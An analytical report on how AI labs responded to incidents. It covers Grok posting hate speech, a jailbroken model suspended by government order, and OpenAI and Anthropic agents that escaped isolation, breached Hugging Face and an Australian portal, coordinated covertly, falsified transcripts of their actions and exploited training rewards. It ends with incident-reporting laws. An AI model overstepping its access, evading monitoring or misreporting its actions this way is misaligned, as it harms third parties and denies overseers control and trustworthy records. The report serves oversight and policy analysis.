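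On July 4, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. Two days later, xAI added a line to Grok's prompt instructing it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. By the morning of July 8, users were accusing Grok of a rightward tilt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

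By then xAI had made another change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it updated software that supplies Grok with instructions and accidentally restored some old ones. Under these, Grok was supposed to match the tone of the post it was answering and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. In its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said the instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts to be engaging. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted instructions for harming a user named Will Stancil.

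xAI noticed the posts on the morning of July 8 and started investigating. It disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be about 3 p.m. Pacific time. Grok therefore kept posting for roughly three hours or more after staff had seen the problem. Few people depend on a bot's replies on a social network for anything essential, so xAI could have paused it first and looked for the cause afterwards.

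That evening xAI announced that it was deleting the posts and had acted to block hate speech before Grok published it. The Journal found from the public record of changes that xAI also removed the line about politically incorrect claims. Late on Friday, July 11, xAI apologised and gave its explanation. Staff had run experiments to find the cause, removing parts of the instructions. They had since deleted the old code and restructured the system, and xAI was publishing the new prompt.

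The next day Musk shifted the emphasis to the foundation model, the underlying model that xAI trains before adding instructions for a particular product. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

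There is evidence for both explanations. In *No, Grok, No*, thezvi relays reports that the public bot misbehaved but the private version of Grok did not, which suggests that the public bot's instructions or other settings mattered. He also doubts that the line about politically incorrect claims could have caused the episode alone, and is confident that it would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He wrote this before xAI disclosed the old instructions, so his doubt doesn't count against xAI's full explanation. Most likely, the instructions set off behaviour that a better-trained model would not have shown. If so, restoring the earlier prompt would stop these posts but leave the model vulnerable to other badly worded instructions.

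xAI did not respond by returning to an older model. On July 9 it released Grok 4, as it had already planned. By July 15 it had to admit that Grok 4 had also called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and found the meme about its predecessor, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). xAI changed the prompts again. Its cleanup had removed posts from X, but the rest of the web still held copies and jokes that a model with a search tool could find.

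xAI had promised after the May incident that nobody would change the prompt without review. In July an update to other software altered Grok's instructions, so the review either did not cover that route, failed to catch the change or was not yet in place. A lab that wants to control its model's instructions has to check the complete text that reaches the model, whatever route it takes.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

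Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

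A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Export controls can apply within a country because the law may treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export.

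Anthropic suspended access to the models for all users because the directive took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The directive did not order it to switch the models off for everyone, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Blocking only some users is one of the milder restrictions O'Brien and colleagues propose, and this case shows why a lab has to build the means to do so beforehand.

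IsDown (2026), which tracks service outages, lists Anthropic's notice of the suspension at 00:50 UTC (8:50 p.m. Eastern time), three and a half hours after the directive arrived. The actual cut-off may have come earlier or later. Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in every region, according to the Amazon notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). More than seven hours after Anthropic's notice, the web-hosting company Netlify, which passes its customers' requests on to AI models, reported that requests to Fable 5 were failing (Pingoru, *Netlify incident*, 2026). Customers who use a model through another company can thus learn of a shutdown well after the lab announces it.

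The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

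If these tests are right, the withdrawal took almost no capability away from attackers. But they are the company's own tests, and Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern, so the two sides' evidence can't be compared. Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial model, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

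To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on July 1 and to cloud customers a little later.

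Fable 5 came back more restricted. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Within days, users were also complaining that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's return and fallout*.

Anthropic had prepared for part of this. It had required customers to accept 30-day data retention to use Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, whereas in 2025 its privacy rules had slowed its engineers. But it had not agreed with the government on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks or on conditions for the model's return. It has since started work on such a scale with other companies and opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and it has promised to notify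 the government quickly of significant findings.

After an ordinary fault, engineers can repair the model, test it and restart it. In this case, Anthropic thought the model was safe throughout but could not restart it without the government's consent. A lab would be in the same position if a court ordered it to take a model offline. A lab's plan for such cases needs lawyers and officials' contact details as much as engineers, and an older model that customers can switch to.

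### Where each lab lost time

| Step | GPT-4o | Claude faults | Grok | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the model or change | April 24–25, 2025 | August 5 and 25–26, 2025 | July 7, 2025, 11 p.m. Pacific | June 9, 2026 |
| First sign | Testers' doubts before release | Complaints in early August | Posts seen on the morning of July 8 | Amazon's report, by June 12 |
| Decision | By April 27 | Early September | July 8 | June 12, by the government |
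| Action | New prompt April 27, rollback from April 28 | Rollbacks September 2, 4 and 12, repair from September 4 | Bot disabled July 8, about 3 p.m. Pacific | Access suspended June 12 |
| Completion | April 29 for free users, with paying users due the same day | September 18 | Replies resumed within days | Return began July 1 |
| Public account | April 29 and May 2 | September 9 and 17 | July 8 and 11 | June 12 and 30 |
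| Changed practice | Behaviour can block a release | Quality tests on the live service | Old code removed, prompt published | Shared severity scale, constant monitoring |

OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise the fault and another day to roll back. It could have avoided both delays by listening to its testers. In 2025, Anthropic took up to a month to find its faults and begin correcting them, then another two weeks to finish deploying one fix. Detecting Anthropic's faults earlier would have helped much more than rolling back faster.

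xAI's incident was the shortest of the three faults, at 16 hours. Part of that was a night in which Grok could post without anyone at xAI stopping it, and the rest was the delay between seeing the posts and disabling the bot. An automatic check for hate speech before publication, which xAI announced only afterwards, might have stopped many of the posts overnight.

Anthropic took only hours to remove Fable 5. Reviewing the evidence, building a new safeguard and getting permission to restore the model took the remaining 18 days.

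These figures can't be used to rank the companies by skill, because some faults were easier to notice than others. Grok's posts were public and shocking, so thousands of people could spot the fault at once, while Claude's errors were scattered through private conversations. The sample is also only four cases, and it is skewed because outsiders seldom hear of a fault that a lab catches within the first hour.

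### What the GPT-4o rollback proves

OpenAI cited the GPT-4o case to the Future of Life Institute as evidence that it can roll back models quickly worldwide. The case is good evidence that it did so once, because OpenAI had a usable earlier version, had staff ready to change the prompt late on a Sunday, and moved most or all of a service with 500 million weekly users back in about a day.

The fault was unusually easy to reverse, though. The older version was known to be less flattering, and many users disliked the new one, so OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing it. The rollback applied to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs itself, so it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could correct a model sold through another company's cloud.

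The case also doesn't show that OpenAI would quickly detect a dangerous capability. Users complain about an irritating chatbot, but someone who gets useful help with a weapon has good reason not to report it. OpenAI would have to find the problem through its own monitoring, and might have to act on a few suspicious conversations instead of a weekend of feedback from millions of users. If the previous version had the same capability, going back to it would not help. OpenAI might then have to shut the model down and accept the disruption it avoided in April 2025 by taking 24 hours to complete the rollback.

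Fable 5 is the closest of these cases to that situation, because the government feared that attackers could use the model's skills. Anthropic removed it within hours, which is better evidence of a working emergency shutdown than the GPT-4o rollback. But Anthropic was under a legal order and thought the withdrawal was a mistake, so we can't infer from this case how readily a lab would withdraw a popular model on its own judgement.

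## Agent incidents of 2026 and the cleanup that followed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype with no customers, so OpenAI had no faulty product to roll back. It had to stop the agents, find out what they had reached, and notify Hugging Face.

OpenAI faced the same tasks after an agent got into an Australian government portal, and Anthropic faced them after its models broke into real systems during tests. Both labs wrote many of their rules for such incidents only afterwards.

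### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. OpenAI wrote in its August 26 technical report that an internal team noticed forbidden internet access around May 26. The team also saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a server supplying their software packages.

On June 27 a security tool alerted staff to scanning activity on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

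The agents' activity overwhelmed the server, which failed late on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then put a rebuilt server into service with the known flaw blocked. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

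Much of the July 5 response was sound, but OpenAI restarted too soon. Staff had closed the route the agents used but hadn't dealt with how the agents were cooperating. Responders had come across the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand its importance. If they had known, they might have asked why supposedly separate agents were working together and whether the rebuilt server would prevent it.

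The decision on June 27 is easier to defend, because scanning a network is normal in a hacking test. But OpenAI would have lost little more than computing time by halting the test. A written rule, such as one to stop any run in which an agent strays from its assigned target, could have removed the need for judgement. Such a rule is especially useful when few senior people are at work. June 27 was a Saturday, and the alerts of July 5 and July 19 came on Sundays.

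Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Detecting the attack and telling Hugging Face

The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

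OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and the investigators don't know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out serious signals from routine security data.

The agents carried out about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Only about 6% of them happened on Monday, July 13, so a security team that waited until Monday to respond would have missed most of the attack. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

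Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI found the connection while investigating agents' activity on its own systems, which its security tool had flagged on July 19. The company says this activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at another company. When they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its own investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

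OpenAI publicly acknowledged its models' role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had told Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence, so nearly all the delay was in detection. For more than a week, Hugging Face defended itself against an unknown attacker while OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents at their source, didn't know its models were involved.

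### Stopping the agents

The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stores passwords and keys. A faster shutdown might have prevented this, even though the attack on Hugging Face was already over.

In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, terminated six computing environments and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They blocked the test from running anywhere in the company, initially cut off all outbound network access from the research system where the agents had been running, and began rebuilding the affected machines.

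Wiping one agent's machine isn't enough if other agents can use what that agent left elsewhere. In one run on July 19, agents regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in storage. These agents came from a different model, so shutting down only the model behind the earlier activity would not have stopped them.

Finding every copy of the main research model took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work using models in its family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It then found another saved version from the same family and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert. An up-to-date inventory of models and the machines running them would probably have shortened the search. OpenAI is now developing a tool to halt tests across the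 company by type of agent or task.

### Repairing the damage

Hugging Face did much of its repair before it knew who had attacked it. It closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. It checked its published software for tampering and found none, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

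Hugging Face investigated the attack with agents that ran on an open-weight model and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days, and it advises other defenders to have a suitable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

OpenAI's cleanup also involved companies other than Hugging Face. Agents had stored files in an account at another company and used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing firm, as a base for the attack. OpenAI preserved the publicly accessible files in the storage account before removing them. It reported the flaws in its package server to JFrog, the software's developer, and helped check the patches, which also help prevent future incidents at other organisations that run the same software.

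Some of the harm was permanent. Changing a stolen password makes it useless, but doesn't undo the agents' download of four private code repositories. Hugging Face could secure its own systems, but it had to rely on OpenAI to search OpenAI's machines for the copies.

The agents had also tried to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small, successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An agent could, for example, make it look as though it had run a different command. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders ultimately see. Both findings can be true if OpenAI kept separate records, but an investigator who relied only on the transcripts might have missed some of what the agents did.

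The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. METR wants future independent investigations to examine whether a developer's countermeasures would address the root causes, according to The Decoder. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months, and suggests starting with a narrower one to establish the basic facts.

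### How OpenAI restarted its work

After the July 7 restart failed within about a day, OpenAI was more cautious, keeping ExploitGym off and not automatically resuming less risky cybersecurity tests. Each kind of work now needs its own approval, subject to controls on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. OpenAI doesn't specify in its report what standard each control must meet, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the approval is. It also set no restart conditions in its November statement about pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

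OpenAI also moved the saved versions of the research models into restricted storage and removed other available copies. These steps mattered because the models had learned some of their bad behavior in training, and fixing the server would not remove it. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems they should not have been using, and some were rewarded for it.

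Anthropic dealt with a milder version of this problem in February 2026, when it noticed signs that Mythos Preview was learning to exploit flaws in how its training tasks were scored. The company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from a version saved before the model had learned the behaviour. The rollback worked because the problem was still confined to training.

### The Medicare breach

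On June 18, 2026, an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model got into a private portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says the agent was searching for answers during an evaluation and did not access personal health records. The company discovered the breach in August, while reviewing past training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on September 10, 84 days after the breach.

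OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find the breach, depending on when in August it did so, and then another 10 to 40 days to report it. Better monitoring could have led to earlier detection. To report the breach sooner, OpenAI needed only a person with the right contact details and permission to write before the analysis was complete.

In late September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches of Australian government websites. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. Asked why the company had not gone directly to ministers, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. However, OpenAI's email went to a general inbox.

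Kwon said OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately, even if it did not fully understand what had happened, and keep them updated. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Nine days later, Lehane said OpenAI contacts victims once it is confident that an incident has occurred. This commitment is looser because it would allow another long delay if OpenAI waited until it understood the breach.

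Kwon told the hearing that, the week before, live monitoring had already allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. It isn't clear whether the 48 hours ran from the breach or from its detection, but either way OpenAI gave notice much faster than in June's case. The Australian government has set up a taskforce to investigate the breaches, and OpenAI is setting up its own local taskforce on managing the risks of more capable AI.

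### Anthropic's incidents and pauses

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Casar's office argues in the letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers to Congress suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

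That claim is slightly too strong, since Anthropic was already improving its monitoring. But Anthropic confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation, and the timing strongly suggests that it led to this discovery. Publishing an incident can therefore help other labs detect theirs. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing.

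At the Sydney hearing in October, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches like OpenAI's of Australian government sites.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, explains what the company stopped after the July incidents and what it required before resuming.

| Activity | Pause | What Anthropic did before resuming | Status on August 31 |
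|---|---|---|---|
| Its own cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Brief | Added live monitoring, moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and reviewed recent transcripts | Running |
| Cybersecurity tests by outside organisations | Length not given | Asked testers to commit to new rules on isolation, monitoring and the limits of each test | Running |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks | Built a monitor designed not to teach models to evade it | Mostly running, with some tasks awaiting manual review or a better monitor |

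These conditions are much more specific than OpenAI's. For example, Anthropic wants outside testers to check their isolation before every test, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin. A monitor should end any run that breaks its stated limits and alert a person. Anthropic also kept some training tasks off because they had not passed review, so it evidently did not make a single restart decision for all its work.

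Anthropic had carried out this kind of restart in the spring. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Around the same time, the company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its normal work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

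But that work largely overlooked tests run by outside organisations, where the three July incidents occurred. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. OpenAI's staff had made a similar mistake on June 27, which suggests that labs need rules about who may dismiss an alarm and on what evidence.

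### Which measures existed beforehand

OpenAI already had an AI safety incident response plan when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It has since started adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour. The table compares the two labs' disclosed arrangements before and after the incidents.

| Measure | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of agents | Security alerts, with checks on models' reasoning mainly for internal coding | Checks on reasoning extended to the training and testing of frontier models |
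| OpenAI's rule for stopping | Unpublished thresholds, and on June 27 a decision by staff on call | Staff should pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false |
| OpenAI's decision-makers | A general response plan | A protocol to settle who decides on pauses, notices to victims and restarts |
| OpenAI's notices to victims | No public commitment to notify before it understood a breach | A promise to notify even with partial information |
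| Anthropic's monitoring of tests | Live checks on some high-risk tests, otherwise mostly samples reviewed later | A monitor that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Anthropic's rules for outside testers | Heavy reliance on correct configuration | A set of practices for every organisation testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards |
| Anthropic's checks on training tasks | Review and re-certification from April | An added monitor and manual review of some high-risk tasks |

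The labs may have had internal rules they haven't published. But OpenAI's existing plan probably didn't make clear who approves a restart, since the company needs to clarify this.

The 30-minute rule is probably OpenAI's most useful change, because staff now need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as they did on June 27. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

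Des Viranna of Altis Consulting complains in Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* that OpenAI made its commitments only after the event and only when a parliament asked for them. He is right about the first point, but OpenAI had announced in August, about six weeks before the hearing, that it would settle who coordinates notices to victims. When it published that plan, it knew, or was about to learn, of the Medicare breach, yet it did not send the email until September 10.

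### The argument that labs under-plan their response

These incidents support an argument that AI labs should put more effort into planning their response:

1. Prevention will sometimes fail.
2. When it does, a faster response reduces the harm.
3. A lab responds faster if it has made the main decisions beforehand.
4. Labs have made too few of those decisions, considering how much they rely on prevention.

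Prevention sometimes fails. OpenAI's agents got past the company's isolation measures, and did so again after a repair. Anthropic's checks before release also missed the problem, and the company acknowledges in a later assessment of its incidents that its auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but says the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to identify before release.

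How much a faster response helps depends on how quickly the harm occurs. OpenAI had two weeks between the June 27 alert and the attack on Hugging Face, which was ample time to stop the agents. It believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate knowing what to look for, and a page would have helped only if staff had then stopped the test. Once the agents could run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several of its clusters, so a response that took days would have been far too slow at that stage.

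The evidence that planning helps is more mixed. On July 20 OpenAI's engineers removed accounts, closed access routes and contacted Hugging Face within hours, although the company had not yet written its protocol for misaligned agents. Skilled people can evidently work out many technical steps as they go. OpenAI did worse at recognising an incident, informing its leaders, deciding when to restart and finding someone to notify in Australia. A plan could settle much of this in advance with a short list of triggers, names and contacts.

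The claim that labs have planned too little is the hardest to check, because they publish little about their plans. The best evidence for it is how many basic rules OpenAI and Anthropic added after their incidents. METR also did not find incident response among the common elements of labs' safety frameworks, which supports the claim. The claim is weaker for some parts of incident response. Anthropic's spring work, for example, shows that it had thought carefully about restarting training.

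The main objection is that better prevention matters more because some harm cannot be undone. Hugging Face can replace a password, but nobody can retrieve the weights of a dangerous model after thousands of people have copied them, or reverse a death. If an agent can do such harm within minutes, even a well-rehearsed team may respond too late. On this view, a lab should spend its next hour of engineering time on stronger isolation.

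An invented example shows when the objection holds. A lab has four incidents a year, each causing 100 units of harm. In one version, 10 units occur immediately and the other 90 build up steadily until the lab contains the incident. In the other, 90 occur immediately and 10 build up.

| Change | Annual harm if most builds up over time | Annual harm if most is immediate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 400 | 400 |
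| Half as many incidents | 200 | 200 |
| Containment in a tenth of the time | 76 | 364 |

Faster containment helps a lot when harm builds up over time but very little when harm is immediate, while preventing half the incidents helps equally in both cases. This comparison leaves out cost. Halving the number of incidents may require rebuilding an entire research network, whereas a lab that has never planned its response may be able to improve it greatly at low cost.

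The Hugging Face attack mostly built up gradually. Agents spent weeks finding ways around their limits before they did serious damage outside OpenAI, and stopping them in June would have protected Hugging Face better than any later repair. Responding early to a small incident can therefore prevent a large one. The objection is much stronger for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since the lab may learn of the misuse only after the user has the instructions.

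Labs should therefore put most of their effort into prevention, particularly where the worst harm would be sudden or irreversible. They should also make preparations that take little work, such as a default rule for stopping tests, a list of contacts and an occasional drill. More ambitious measures, such as a system that can halt every agent in the company, compete with other work for engineers, but labs can move those engineers from product development instead of from other safety work, as Anthropic did in the spring.

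## What laws require of labs after an incident

The federal practices for agent incidents are voluntary, so the binding rules written for frontier labs come mainly from California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. All four require labs to report certain incidents to a government. The three state laws don't require a lab to be able to roll back a model or switch it off, so a lab could comply by promptly reporting an incident even if it couldn't stop it.

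### Who has to report, and what

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All of these developers must report incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework, and only large ones face fines.

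New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version, closer to California's law, in March 2026. SB 315 uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, the Springfield Business Journal reports.

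California and Illinois require reports of "critical safety incidents", which fall into four categories:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

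A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls New York's definition virtually identical.

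These categories leave out most problems with released models. If an updated model gave thousands of people bad medical advice, the lab would probably not have to report it to any of the three states.

California's definition was broader in July 2025, when it included any unauthorised access to weights and any loss of control that damaged property, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September, legislators had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, one of several changes made in response to the bill's opponents, according to the committee's later analysis.

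The EU AI Act's incident rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

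The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for labs to show that they comply with the AI Act. It adds specific deadlines for reporting incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

### Deadlines

| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
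| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the lab has grounds for a reasonable belief that one occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| California and Illinois | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | Police or another suitable authority |
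| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | As above |

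The Code's deadlines run from when the lab learns that its model was involved.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how many days it allows. Suppose a lab finds logs on a Monday that strongly suggest a reportable incident, and takes three weeks to confirm it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the report is due on Thursday of the first week. In California, the lab could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, and report five weeks after finding the logs.

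These deadlines don't help if the lab doesn't notice the incident. The three state laws also require labs to notify officials but not victims, and California and Illinois exempt the reports from public-records requests. Officials may pass a report to other parts of government, but a rule like California's would not by itself have shortened the 84 days that Australia waited to hear about the Medicare breach.

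A report to California need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. New York requires the same, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management information. Signatories to the EU's Code must also provide the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and what they have done in response. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then send a final report within 60 days.

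### Whether a lab must have a response plan

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", but it doesn't specify what the description must contain. The July 2025 version of the bill was much more demanding and would have required a lab to describe "in specific detail" how it would monitor for incidents and respond to them, including whom it would notify and when.

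The earlier wording would have answered several questions that labs' public statements leave open. The final wording lets a lab comply by writing a general paragraph, which is also legally safer than a precise promise. The lab can redact details to protect security or trade secrets, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

New York also requires large developers to publish a framework. Illinois will require one from January 2028, covering the same topics as California's. It also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm with no financial interest in the lab. The auditors can read unredacted documents and must report whether the lab has substantially complied. They must also assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. Within 30 days, the lab must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy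 of the report.

This audit is the closest any of the state laws comes to an outside check on a response plan. An auditor could discover that a lab doesn't have the duty roster it promised in its framework. But a lab whose framework doesn't mention drills can pass without ever having held one. California's bill once included audits too, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them.

Under the EU's Code, a lab gives its safety framework to the AI Office and commits to having adequate staff and procedures for tracking and reporting serious incidents. The Code sets no maximum time for a rollback.

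### Duties to restrict or withdraw a model

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability before they began training a model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to have that ability, and the law as passed doesn't require the disclosure.

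The EU goes furthest, with an AI Act that lets the European Commission request that a lab restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a lab that doesn't comply. In EU law, withdrawing a product means stopping its supply, while recalling it means getting it back from users or disabling it. A lab can do both with a model on its own machines, but it can only withdraw an open-weight model.

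The Code of Practice also commits labs to act without waiting for the Commission. If a lab decides that a model's systemic risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead. The Code therefore implicitly requires labs to have a way to restrict or remove a model, but it doesn't require them to keep an earlier version ready, act within a set number of hours or test that method.

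The AI Act requires a stop button or something similar for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This duty applies to the particular application, so an employer could stop using the screening software while the underlying model continued to serve everyone else.

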